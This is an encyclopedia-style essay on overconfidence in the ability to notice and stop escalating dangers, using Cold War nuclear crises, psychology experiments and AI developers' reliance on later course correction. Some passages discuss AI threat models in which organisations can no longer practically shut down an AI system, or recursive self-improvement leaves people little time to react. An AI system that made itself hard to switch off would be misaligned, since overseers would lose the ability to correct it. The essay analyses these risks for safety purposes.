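# Overconfidence in noticing and reversing escalation before it is too late

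## What is assumed when someone plans to pull back in time?

Overconfidence in noticing and reversing escalation is the tendency of people in charge of something dangerous to overestimate their chance of noticing trouble and stopping it before serious harm becomes unavoidable. It is one form of the general habit of misjudging one's own abilities, which psychologists study. Nuclear strategists, software engineers and AI developers encounter it because many of their plans accept known risks at the start and rely on a later chance to stop.

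In January 1974, President Richard Nixon ordered the Pentagon to prepare limited nuclear strikes as alternatives to a war plan whose smallest option had recently required some 3,200 bombs and warheads (Burr, 2005, *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*). According to the proposal, published in the official documentary series Foreign Relations of the United States, the new options "must control escalation" so that a war could end at the lowest feasible level. Philip Odeen, of the National Security Council staff, had argued in 1972 that such strikes might "stop the war quickly and at a low level of destruction".

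Google DeepMind's safety plan for very capable AI also depends on being able to correct mistakes along the way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large sudden jumps in general ability, so developers can keep testing their methods and catch flawed assumptions as models improve. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made a similar promise, quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*.

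### The five steps

An *escalation* is a process in which danger grows in steps, each making the next more likely or harder to undo. War is the familiar example, but a company that hands more and more of its work to an AI system can also be in one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, and still find it hard to do so once it has no workable alternative.

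*Pulling back* means stopping or undoing an escalation after a warning sign and before the point of no return. Five steps must all succeed:

1. A *warning sign* appears: an observable event that, read correctly, shows that danger is growing.
2. Someone recognises the sign for what it is.
3. People with the authority to act decide to act.
4. Their action works.
5. All of this happens before the *point of no return*, the moment after which no available action prevents the harm, whether or not anyone notices it.

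For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki give a shorter chain of steps (detect, understand, decide, intervene). They add that an automatic limit can trip before anyone understands the problem, and that some safeguards block a hazardous action without anyone first detecting a danger. A plan that relies on such devices depends less on human judgment.

The 1974 plan relied heavily on leaders in both capitals being able to pull back in time, and officials in Washington knew this. At a meeting in August 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security assistant, predicted that the Soviets "will be looking for excuses not to escalate". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, answered that they could get into escalation "by misunderstanding or by a misguessing of indications", which casts doubt on the second step. General John Meyer, who headed Strategic Air Command, doubted that Soviet leaders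 in a crisis would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. An earlier Pentagon study had concluded that American command centres were neither survivable nor capable enough to conduct a limited nuclear war. This calls the fourth step into question, because someone must be alive to send an order to stop and have a working line to send it on.

A plan to pull back in time works only if every step succeeds, so it can be weak even when each step looks solid. If each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole plan works about 59 percent of the time.

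The chain from recognition to decision to action can also stall partway. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). That same month the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If Amodei is right, the industry has recognized the warning sign and is partway through deciding how to respond, but the endorsement won't slow development until the laboratories act on it.

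People can pass the point of no return without any visible sign. A rower drifting towards a waterfall passes it where the current becomes faster than they can row, but the water there looks the same as it does upstream. The harm comes later, and people often don't learn of the danger until later either. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) mentions asbestos, which builders and manufacturers used widely before anyone realised that it damaged health. A later ban could not help workers who had already breathed in enough to harm them.

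Under this definition, the point at which it is too late depends on which actions are available, so preparation can move it. For example, a hospital with a tested backup can shut down a faulty system when the shutdown would otherwise do as much harm as the fault. To locate the point, people therefore need to know what they could still do about the danger as well as how it is developing.

The fifth step succeeds only if *response time* is shorter than *available time*. Available time is the time between the first readable warning sign and the point of no return. Response time is the time people need to notice a sign, agree on its meaning, decide, and make the decision take effect.

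The remaining terms come from several fields. A *false alarm* is a warning when there is no real danger. A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not; the usual nuclear example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In AI, a *warning shot* is a limited failure that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. *Brinkmanship* means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to make an opponent give way. Anyone who practises it needs the risk to be real but expects to be able to end it once the opponent yields. In software engineering, a *rollback* returns a system to an earlier version after a bad change. A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if a model reaches such a threshold.

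### When a belief about stopping is overconfident

*Overconfidence* means rating one's ability, or the accuracy of one's judgment, higher than the record supports. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* defines it more briefly as being more confident than accurate. A failed attempt to stop does not prove overconfidence, because someone who gives each of ten crises a 90 percent chance of ending safely should expect one of them to end badly. A commander who feels certain and succeeds by luck is still overconfident. In nuclear policy the word often means something else, and Chatham House uses it for policymakers who overrate their own country's military capabilities. A government can avoid that mistake and still overrate its ability to stop.

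Psychologists themselves long used one word for three errors, which Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, pulled apart.

*Overestimation* is rating one's own performance, level of control or chance of success too high. A software team overestimates itself if it expects to catch and undo nine bad releases in ten but manages only six. Roughly 64 percent of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted examined this error. People overestimate themselves mostly on hard tasks and tend to underrate themselves on easy ones. Similarly, they are most likely to overrate their control when they have little, and they tend to underrate it when they have a lot. Someone planning to halt a fast-moving danger is likely to have little control over it, and so may overrate that control.

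Vanity need not come into it. In Moore and Healy's model a person expects a score of *m* before a task and afterwards has a rough impression, *y*, of how it went. A sensible estimate of the true score is then a weighted average,

estimate = α*m* + (1 − α)*y*,

where α lies between zero and one and grows as the impression becomes less reliable. If the task was harder than expected, the true score lies below *m*. The estimate lands, on average, between the two, and is therefore too high. Suppose a team expected to catch eight dangerous faults in ten and really catches two. If it gives equal weight to its expectation and to an impression that is right on average, it will settle on five. A team that has never had to stop anything has no impression to weigh, and its estimate simply stays at eight.

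*Overplacement* is rating oneself too high relative to others. An AI company overplaces itself if it believes, without support from either company's record, that its staff would halt a dangerous training run sooner than a rival's staff would. It can then use this belief to justify racing, on the grounds that the more careful company should lead. But people can overestimate themselves without overplacing themselves. On hard tasks, they overrate their own results and still think they did worse than everyone else. Moore and Healy explain that people know even less about others than about themselves, so their estimates of others stay even closer to what they expected beforehand. If that carries over to a nuclear crisis, a leader may put too much faith in his own ability to stop and still more in his opponent's. Kissinger's prediction about Soviet restraint would fit this pattern, though a single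 remark cannot establish the cause.

*Overprecision* is being too sure that one's judgments are accurate. Experimenters ask people, for instance, how long the Nile is, and have them give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the answer. Such ranges contain it less than half the time. Moore and Healy judge this error more persistent than the other two because some ways of asking the question reduce it but none produces the opposite error. Someone who plans to stop in time is overprecise if they are too sure how many days a crisis will leave for talks, or how many generations of models will pass before a dangerous ability appears. An official who is sure that it is already too late is also overprecise if the evidence leaves the matter open.

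Practice can reduce some of this overconfidence. Weather forecasters are good at predicting rain over the next day or so because they predict it constantly and learn the result right away. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* contrasts them with people who judge nuclear brinkmanship or untested military technology, who have very few results to learn from.

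### Two claims that are easily confused with it

People often confuse "we can stop it in time" with "it probably won't happen" or "we would get through it". Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish the three defences these claims rely on. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response keeps one that has started from reaching global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Their subject is human extinction, but the division also applies to smaller disasters, and pulling back falls mostly under response.

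Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. Decades without a nuclear war may show that such wars seldom start, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could end one after the first exchange. Shelters and food stores would help people survive a nuclear war but would not shorten it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also allow for harms with so much momentum that people cannot halt them. In those cases, safety depends entirely on a low chance of the harm starting or a good chance of surviving it.

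The 1974 policy did not treat control as certain. It kept the massive strike options in case escalation "cannot be controlled". But those options only offered a way to keep fighting and did not provide another way to stop.

### What the belief changes at the start

A government's confidence that it can stop an escalation matters most when it is choosing a policy, before anything has gone wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a policy sets off an escalation and *s* the chance of pulling back from it in time. The risk of disaster is then *p*(1 − *s*). A government that will accept a 1 percent risk and believes that *s* is 95 percent can approve a policy with a *p* of 20 percent. If *s* is really 50 percent, the risk is 10 percent, ten times what the government accepted, and it may learn this only in the middle of a crisis.

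Some experimental evidence points the same way. In simulated war games, according to *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, more overconfident players were more likely to attack because they were more likely to believe they would win. Confidence in winning is closely related to confidence in stopping, but applying the finding to the latter is an inference. *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues directly that overconfidence in the controllability of nuclear weapons is itself a source of danger. State Department planning staff had a similar worry in December 1973, when they warned Kissinger that "controlled nuclear escalation" could breed overconfidence about the range of situations in which it would be useful. Kissinger wrote on their paper that it was good, "though I disagree with much of it."

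### The case for waiting

Relying on later correction is still often the right policy. Many early fears turn out to be false alarms, and a society that acted on all of them would give up a great deal for nothing. People who design precautions before they understand a danger may also guard against the wrong thing. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company at first withheld its early language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious uses, and it now considers that caution out of proportion to the system's apparent power. It prefers what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems one after another, learning from each, and giving society time to adapt.

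Stopping later is often feasible, too. Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that an off switch is enough for advanced AI, but they grant that it is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, since someone can disconnect a model that runs on known machines.

Let *c* be the loss from acting now, *q* the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm if nobody stops it, and *s* the chance that people who wait will still stop it in time. Leaving aside the loss from the later correction, the expected loss from waiting is *q*(1 − *s*)*H*, so waiting is better when this is less than *c*. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a harm of 1,000 units, and the precaution loses 5 units. If *s* is 95 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 1 unit, so waiting is better. If *s* is 50 percent, the expected loss is 10 units, and acting now is better. The choice between them therefore depends on an honest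 estimate of *s*. Waiting can raise *s* if people use the time to learn how to stop, and this is probably the best argument for iterative deployment.

The argument weakens as *H* grows. Shah and colleagues treat severe harms separately because developers cannot wait for such harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them, and must prepare before they have clear evidence that the dangerous capabilities exist. OpenAI also treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic, but in *AI progress and recommendations* it leaves open whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems capable of recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). The company expects safety research to inform that decision. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that automated research could set off such a feedback loop, leaving people very little calendar time to notice a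 problem and react.

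## Do people overestimate their ability to stop?

Psychologists and economists can study *s*, the chance of stopping in time, only indirectly, because a nuclear crisis can't be repeated as an experiment. They ask people when they will stop, give them a temptation or a losing bet, and count how many do as they said. In the experiments closest to the question, people stop later or less often than they planned. Other experiments test the separate steps of noticing, deciding and acting in time, and some of those results have held up better than others.

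### Confidence in one's own restraint

In *The restraint bias* (2009), Loran Nordgren, Frank van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt report four studies testing what they call *restraint bias*, the tendency to overestimate one's control over impulses such as hunger and craving.

In the most informative of the four studies, researchers gave 53 smokers a sham test of impulse control and assigned high and low scores at random. The smokers could then win money by watching the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without lighting up, with a larger prize for keeping a cigarette closer. They could leave it in another room, put it on the desk, hold it in their hand, or keep it unlit in their mouth. High scorers typically held the cigarette in their hand, while low scorers left it on the desk. The high scorers were also three times as likely to smoke, according to National Geographic's *People who think they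 are more restrained are more likely to succumb*.

Because the scores were random, the difference probably came from the smokers' beliefs about their willpower rather than their actual willpower. The harm came early, when those beliefs influenced how much temptation they chose to face. A government makes the same kind of mistake when it overrates *s* and therefore accepts a riskier policy.

The result is fragile, though. With 53 people in two groups, a threefold difference can depend on a handful of smokers. The harder versions also paid more, and someone might sensibly accept a greater risk of failing for a bigger prize, so a higher failure rate doesn't necessarily reflect a mistake.

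The other studies found similar results with weaker designs. Nordgren offered 79 people at a cafeteria a snack of their choice, plus four euros if they brought it back uneaten a week later. People who thought highly of their impulse control tended to pick a more tempting snack and were less likely to return it. He also interviewed 55 people who had given up smoking for three weeks. The most confident spent more time around smokers and kept cigarettes within reach, and more of them had relapsed four months later. Their confidence was not randomly assigned, so something else may explain both the confidence and the relapse. For example, people who still half wanted to smoke may have convinced themselves they were safe.

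Many psychologists believed in a related idea about self-control, *ego depletion*, which holds that using willpower on one task leaves less for the next. Vohs (2021) reported a much stricter test, a replication across many laboratories with the analysis fixed in advance, and found an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. This result does not bear directly on restraint bias, which concerns what people believe about their willpower, not whether it runs out. But it is a reason to be cautious about small studies in this field.

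### Planned and actual stopping after losses

The evidence about money is much stronger. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage, most of whom were betting on exchange rates with borrowed money. When traders opened a position, the brokerage made them set a loss and a gain at which it would close automatically. Traders could change both limits afterwards, and the brokerage recorded every change, so the researchers could compare each plan with what the trader then did.

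Traders most often planned to cut their losses early. About 46 percent usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, 32 percent usually did the reverse, and the rest usually kept the two equal. But traders most often responded to losses by moving the loss limit further away, and to gains by selling before they reached the gain limit. After adjusting for borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points wider than its loss limit. By the time positions closed, the median loss limit was 5.46 points wider than the gain limit.

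A trader who moves a limit may have learned something new about the currency, although half of all positions lasted less than four hours, which leaves little time for news. Traders also kept to many of their plans, closing 46 percent of positions without revising either limit.

To rule out new information as an explanation, Heimer and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which everyone knew the odds. Participants could bet 50 cents on the equivalent of a coin toss, up to 26 times in a row, and could quit whenever they liked. One group of 99 had to set binding gain and loss limits in advance. Of the 94 who went on to bet, 84 percent planned to quit sooner after losses than after gains, with an average loss limit of $4.20 and an average gain limit of $7.99. Another group, who played without fixed limits, were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first toss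 than after winning it, the opposite of what most of the first group had planned.

A two-round version shows how a sensible-looking plan can come apart. Suppose each bet wins or loses $10 with equal chances, and a player plans to bet again after a win and to stop after a loss. The possible results are then:

- a gain of $20, with a chance of one in four;
- no change, with a chance of one in four;
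- a loss of $10, with a chance of one in two.

On average the player gains nothing, but the plan offers a small chance of a large win and caps the loss at $10. People tend to overweight small chances, so the plan looks better than a single toss. If the player loses the first toss, they can accept the $10 loss or bet again, with an even chance of getting back to zero or of losing $20. A second $10 loss usually hurts less than the first, so betting again becomes attractive even though the odds have not changed since the player made the plan.

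The option to quit also made people more willing to start. Participants who faced a series of bets were at least 20 percentage points more likely to accept the first one than participants who faced a single bet. Someone who would refuse a risk on its own may therefore accept it when they plan to quit later, and then not quit.

People partly foresee this. In the experiment, the share who accepted the first bet was 13 percentage points higher when binding limits would hold them to their plan. Phone users show similar foresight. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that 89 percent of those who could set daily limits on their own apps did so.

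But in a further experiment, people were about as willing to start betting under limits they could override as under binding ones. The 149 participants stated their limits and then learned whether these were binding. Among those with overridable limits who reached one, 80.7 percent kept betting. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". It is the most direct evidence here that people overrate their ability to stop, because the experiment compares the same people before and after they started betting, under known odds, and their willingness to start indicates how much they trusted the limit.

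How people think about a loss also seems to matter. After the first toss, the researchers asked 160 participants for the most they would be willing to lose or gain in total, and their answers returned to the original pattern of stopping sooner after losses. The question gave them no new facts but turned their attention from the last toss to the final result.

### Recognising the danger

Gamblers can see at once that they have lost, but in many escalations the first difficulty is reading an ambiguous sign, and other people can make that harder. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students wait in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who waited alone, 75 percent reported it. The figure was 38 percent when three real participants waited together, and 10 percent when a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Each person in a group looked to the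 others to judge whether the smoke mattered, and saw people who appeared calm.

*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* describes a related test by Brown University researchers, who used a fire alarm and 150 participants, half of them in virtual reality. Of 50 people who heard the alarm alone, 26 walked to the exit. Only 9 of 50 did so beside someone who glanced at the alarm and went on working, but when the other person got up and left, 38 of 50 followed. One person's reaction can therefore speed up or slow down a group's response.

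A larger body of work supports the general bystander effect. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, recounts that Latané and Steve Nida pooled 56 comparisons in 1981, and in 48 of them people helped more often when alone. About 75 percent of people on their own helped, against fewer than 53 percent in groups. A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues again found a moderate effect, but a weaker one when the emergency was clearly dangerous. That is partly good news for crisis management, but bystanders hold people back most while a sign is still ambiguous, as early warning signs usually are.

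These experiments measure failures to respond, not overconfidence. But Latané and Darley wrote that participants kept denying afterwards that the others had influenced them, however the researchers asked. Someone who doesn't know about an influence is unlikely to allow for it when planning.

People also find it hard to judge how fast a danger is growing. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew by a roughly constant multiple and asked them to continue it. Often two-thirds of the answers were below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and neither did daily experience with growing quantities.

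This kind of error makes people think they have more time than they do. Suppose an index of danger doubles every month, has gone from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, and reaches the point of no return at 64. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 4 a month, as it did last month, would think there are 14 months left, when there are only three.

The finding also held outside the laboratory during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast, 2020) found that Americans in March 2020 saw the spread of the virus as closer to a straight line than it was. This time instructions helped, as people who were warned about the error gave higher estimates of growth and were more willing to support distancing. The underestimation looks solid, but the evidence on whether a warning can correct it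 is mixed.

### Deciding to stop

People who recognize a warning sign may still carry on, especially if stopping means admitting a mistake. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He had 240 business students play an executive who distributes research money between two divisions of a company. Half chose which division got the first investment, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. Each student then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had gone badly gave that division about $13 million on average, compared with less than $10 million in each of the other three conditions.

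Staw used the term *escalating commitment* for people putting more into a failing course of action. Danger can also escalate without anyone investing anything, and each kind of escalation can worsen the other when leaders respond to each setback by raising the stakes.

The effect does not appear everywhere. J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek (1993) adapted the experiment to decisions about advertising and product design, and found little sign of it among 365 participants. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues later pooled the research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012) and found that responsibility for the original decision was still one of several factors associated with putting more money into a failing project. The tendency seems real but dependent on the situation. Putting more money into a struggling project may also be right, so the experiments are evidence of error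 only where people invest more because they made the original decision, not because of the project's prospects.

The economist George Loewenstein argues that people in a calm, or "cold", state mispredict what they will want in a "hot" one, such as hunger, pain, fear or craving. When he and Dan Ariely asked 35 male students about their likely sexual behaviour, those who were aroused said they were more willing to take risks and to do things that the others disapproved of. The sample was tiny and the answers were only predictions, but similar gaps appear with other feelings. People in a study by Nordgren underestimated how much holding a hand in icy water would hurt their performance on a memory test, unless their hand was in the water when they answered. National Geographic mentions a study in which heroin users would pay less for a substitute drug when they were not craving.

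Leaders in a crisis may be either less or more willing to pull back than they expected. Anger and humiliation may push them on, but fear may make them stop sooner than their plans required. Loewenstein's work gives reason to distrust predictions people make while calm, whether they predict stopping or continuing. Officials who write crisis plans ahead of time are predicting what exhausted and frightened people, possibly including themselves, will do.

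### Waiting when effects lag

People can stop too late because they misjudge how long stopping takes to work. John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney studied this error in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (2007). Many people think climate change is serious but are content to wait for more evidence before cutting emissions deeply. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suspected that these people believe climate change can be reversed quickly.

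The physics works like a bathtub. The water level depends on the whole history of what has flowed in and out:

change in level = inflow − outflow.

The level rises as long as the inflow exceeds the outflow, even if someone is turning the tap down. When the two researchers ran their experiments, greenhouse gas emissions were about twice as large as removals from the atmosphere. If 2 units flow in each year and 1 flows out, the level still rises by half a unit a year after the inflow is cut to 1.5. It falls only when the inflow drops below the outflow.

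The researchers showed graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a path on which the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rises and then levels off, and asked them to sketch the emissions that would produce it. Of 212 students, 84 percent broke the bathtub rule, which is that a level rises whenever more flows in than out. Most drew emissions staying above removals indefinitely, even though the level held steady. The common shortcut was to draw emissions with the same shape as the carbon dioxide level, as if emissions only had to stop rising for the level to stop rising too.

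In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) tried to eliminate the error by using simpler graphs, familiar subjects such as people entering and leaving a shop, and rewards for correct answers. Many participants still failed. Helen Fischer, Christina Degen and Joachim Funke (2015) later found that people do considerably better when the problem is described in words instead of graphs, so some of the failure comes from how the problem is presented. A wrong sketch does not prove that a person will favour delay, since people also put off action because it is expensive or because they doubt the danger.

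Still, anyone who makes the bathtub error will underestimate response time, because they will count the time needed to notice and decide but forget that accumulated danger takes time to reduce. Halting weapons production, for example, leaves every existing weapon in place.

### Experts, groups and higher stakes

Most of the people in these experiments were students, online volunteers or small investors. The laboratory gamblers could lose at most $13. In the Kellogg School of Management's announcement of the restraint-bias study, Nordgren suggested that the finding might raise questions about the oversight of business and political leaders, but the study was about smoking and snacking. Higher stakes could make people more careful, but they could also bring stronger feelings and make failure harder to admit. The brokerage customers moved their limits even though they were risking their own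 money.

Experience helps in some settings. Lei Feng and Mark Seasholes (2005) followed investors in China and found that sophistication and trading experience together removed the reluctance to sell at a loss, although these investors still sold winners too readily. Crisis leaders don't have the many clear results that investors and weather forecasters can learn from, and someone who comes through one near miss may take it as proof of skill. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants also gained nothing from everyday contact with growth.

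Making decisions in a group doesn't reliably prevent escalation. Glen Whyte (1993) gave decisions about failing projects to individuals and to groups, and the groups chose to continue more often and committed more resources. A group can still correct its members when someone in it is willing to dissent or act first.

Organisations also have audits, deadlines and separate safety staff, which a student in a laboratory lacks. Such procedures can help, but traders could override the brokerage's compulsory loss limit when they most wanted to. Some of the best evidence from real organisations comes from banks, where regulators and auditors routinely look for bad loans. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks tended to recognise and write off more bad loans after senior managers had left. The managers who had overseen the lending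 were apparently slower to give up on the loans than their replacements were.

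## Did leaders in nuclear crises see how close they were?

A president in a nuclear crisis has spy planes, codebreakers and thousands of analysts, but he knows only what his people find, understand and pass on. Twice in the Cold War, during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and a NATO exercise in 1983, American leaders lacked facts that bore directly on the risk of war. Sometimes nobody on their side had the facts, and in other cases a subordinate had them or analysts misread the evidence.

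### Cuba, October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced the discovery eight days later and ordered a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba.

American intelligence assessed the missiles themselves well. Heitchue (2022) explains in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that analysts compared the photographs with secret manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, to judge how soon each site could fire. The CIA judged that crews could have launched some missiles that week, which later proved correct.

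The CIA did worse at estimating the number of Soviet troops in Cuba. In February 1963 its director still put the number during the crisis at about 22,000, when the true number was 41,902. An officer in the CIA unit that ran covert operations against Cuba later testified that the unit had estimated 45,000 to 50,000 in September 1962, and that the agency's analysts had received the figure. Nobody has established why they disregarded it. The historians James Blight and David Welch suspect that the analysts mistook the troops for a training mission because they expected one.

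Those troops had 98 nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. By 25 October American planes had photographed a launcher for one such weapon, the Luna rocket. Analysts knew it could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, but officials thought nuclear ones unlikely. Analysts also mistook the cruise missiles that went with 80 of the warheads for ordinary coastal defences. No one in Washington knew that the warheads were there, or that Soviet troops had moved nuclear cruise missiles to within 15 miles of the American base at Guantánamo Bay, as Vanity Fair later reported.

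Kennedy's military advisers recommended an invasion without knowing any of this. As late as 2 November, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him the invasion plan was "adequate and feasible" provided that nobody used nuclear weapons on the battlefield (National Security Archive, 2012). It is uncertain whether Soviet commanders would have fired such weapons. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said commanders had oral permission to use them against a landing, but the defence minister never signed the written version, and on 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its order. The National Security Archive thinks Soviet troops would in all likelihood have fired them in the first salvo, while Gribkov wrote only of an "outside possibility" that an enterprising commander would have done so.

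On that same Saturday, 27 October, a U-2 from Alaska strayed over the Soviet Union, and Soviet fighters took off to shoot it down. The plane was missing there for an hour and a quarter, during which the Air Force told neither Kennedy nor his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, according to the National Security Archive's *Missing Over the Soviet Union* (2008). American F-102 fighters went up to escort it home. Ground crews had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones when the alert level rose earlier that week, as ArcticToday recounts in *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that little besides the pilots' discipline prevented them from firing. Officers in Alaska knew about the stray plane and the nuclear missiles. The next day Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy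 that Soviet forces could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

A day earlier the Air Force had launched an Atlas intercontinental missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, in a test scheduled before the crisis. Sagan found that by then it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have taken the launch for the start of an attack. People at Vandenberg knew about both the test and the warheads, but apparently nobody asked the White House whether the test should still go ahead.

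Sometimes a warning reached an organisation but not the person in danger. On the 27th, Major Rudolf Anderson was flying another U-2 over Cuba when the crew of a second American plane detected the radar that guides Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. Heitchue writes that the crew radioed a warning to the centre that controlled both flights but had no way of reaching Anderson. A missile brought down his plane and killed him.

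The same day, American ships were dropping small practice explosives to signal a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. Kennedy knew about the method, and Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but Soviet submarine officers later said they had never received it. No American knew that each of the four Soviet submarines in the area carried a nuclear torpedo. The captains also had conflicting orders. Before they sailed, commanders told them to use the torpedo if American forces attacked them underwater, but their sealed written orders allowed them to use it only on instruction from Moscow.

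Witnesses disagree about what happened aboard B-59. Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled that its exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Orlov said Savitsky calmed down after talking to Vasily Arkhipov and another officer. Popular versions exaggerate this into a veto by Arkhipov that saved the world. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, doubted Orlov's story. Arkhipov himself recalled the danger coming later, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it, which Savitsky could have mistaken for an attack. Whichever account is right, the American crews did not know they were risking a nuclear attack.

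Kennedy feared war even without knowing these details. His aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put it nearer one in a hundred. Kennedy and Bundy had sat in the same meetings, but the information they had did little to settle how likely war was. Kennedy's fear still helped him act cautiously. His advisers had agreed beforehand that an attack on a U-2 would justify striking Soviet anti-aircraft sites, but after Anderson's death he chose to wait. However, he could not call off a missile test because nobody had told him about it.

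### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise came at a tense time. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard on 1 September, and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. NATO also used new message formats that year and, unlike in earlier years, asked its staff to play out the rise from normal readiness to full alert.

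In response, Soviet commanders took precautions that American intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise, part of its official documentary history, quotes a list of them from a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel. Soviet helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. From 4 to 10 November, commanders in the forward area stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers.

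An American report on part of this activity reached Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, on 5 November. As he recalled in a 1989 memorandum, the Soviet air force in East Germany had ordered each fighter-bomber regiment to arm a squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied everywhere, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. Perroots told his commander that this was probably a reaction to the exercise and that he saw too little evidence to raise the real American alert level. A report that the alert in Poland included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons was dated 2 December, three weeks after the exercise had ended. (The memorandum appeared in an appendix to the same history, also titled *Editorial Note*, which the State Department has since removed, according to the National Security Archive (2025).)

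Analysts did not at first find the halt in flying strange, because 7 November was a Soviet holiday. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the President's Daily Brief, the main intelligence summary for the White House, did not mention the exercise or the Soviet response at the time. In May and August 1984, the intelligence agencies assured President Ronald Reagan that Soviet leaders "do not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict". A June memorandum from the CIA's director gave a more worrying list of Soviet preparations, which Reagan called "really scary".

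The 1990 board reviewed hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, and concluded that the agencies had understated the danger. It found the two estimates overconfident and thought analysts had defended them by explaining away facts that didn't fit. This is overprecision, since the analysts could have been right about Moscow and still too sure of their judgment. The board conceded that its criticism drew on later information, much of it from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain and defected in 1985.

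The historian Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Moscow never expected an attack. He relies largely on archives from the Soviet Union's former allies. East German officers knew the outline of the exercise beforehand and reported that the nuclear phase served its training aims and did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers were listening to the communication lines NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a genuine order.

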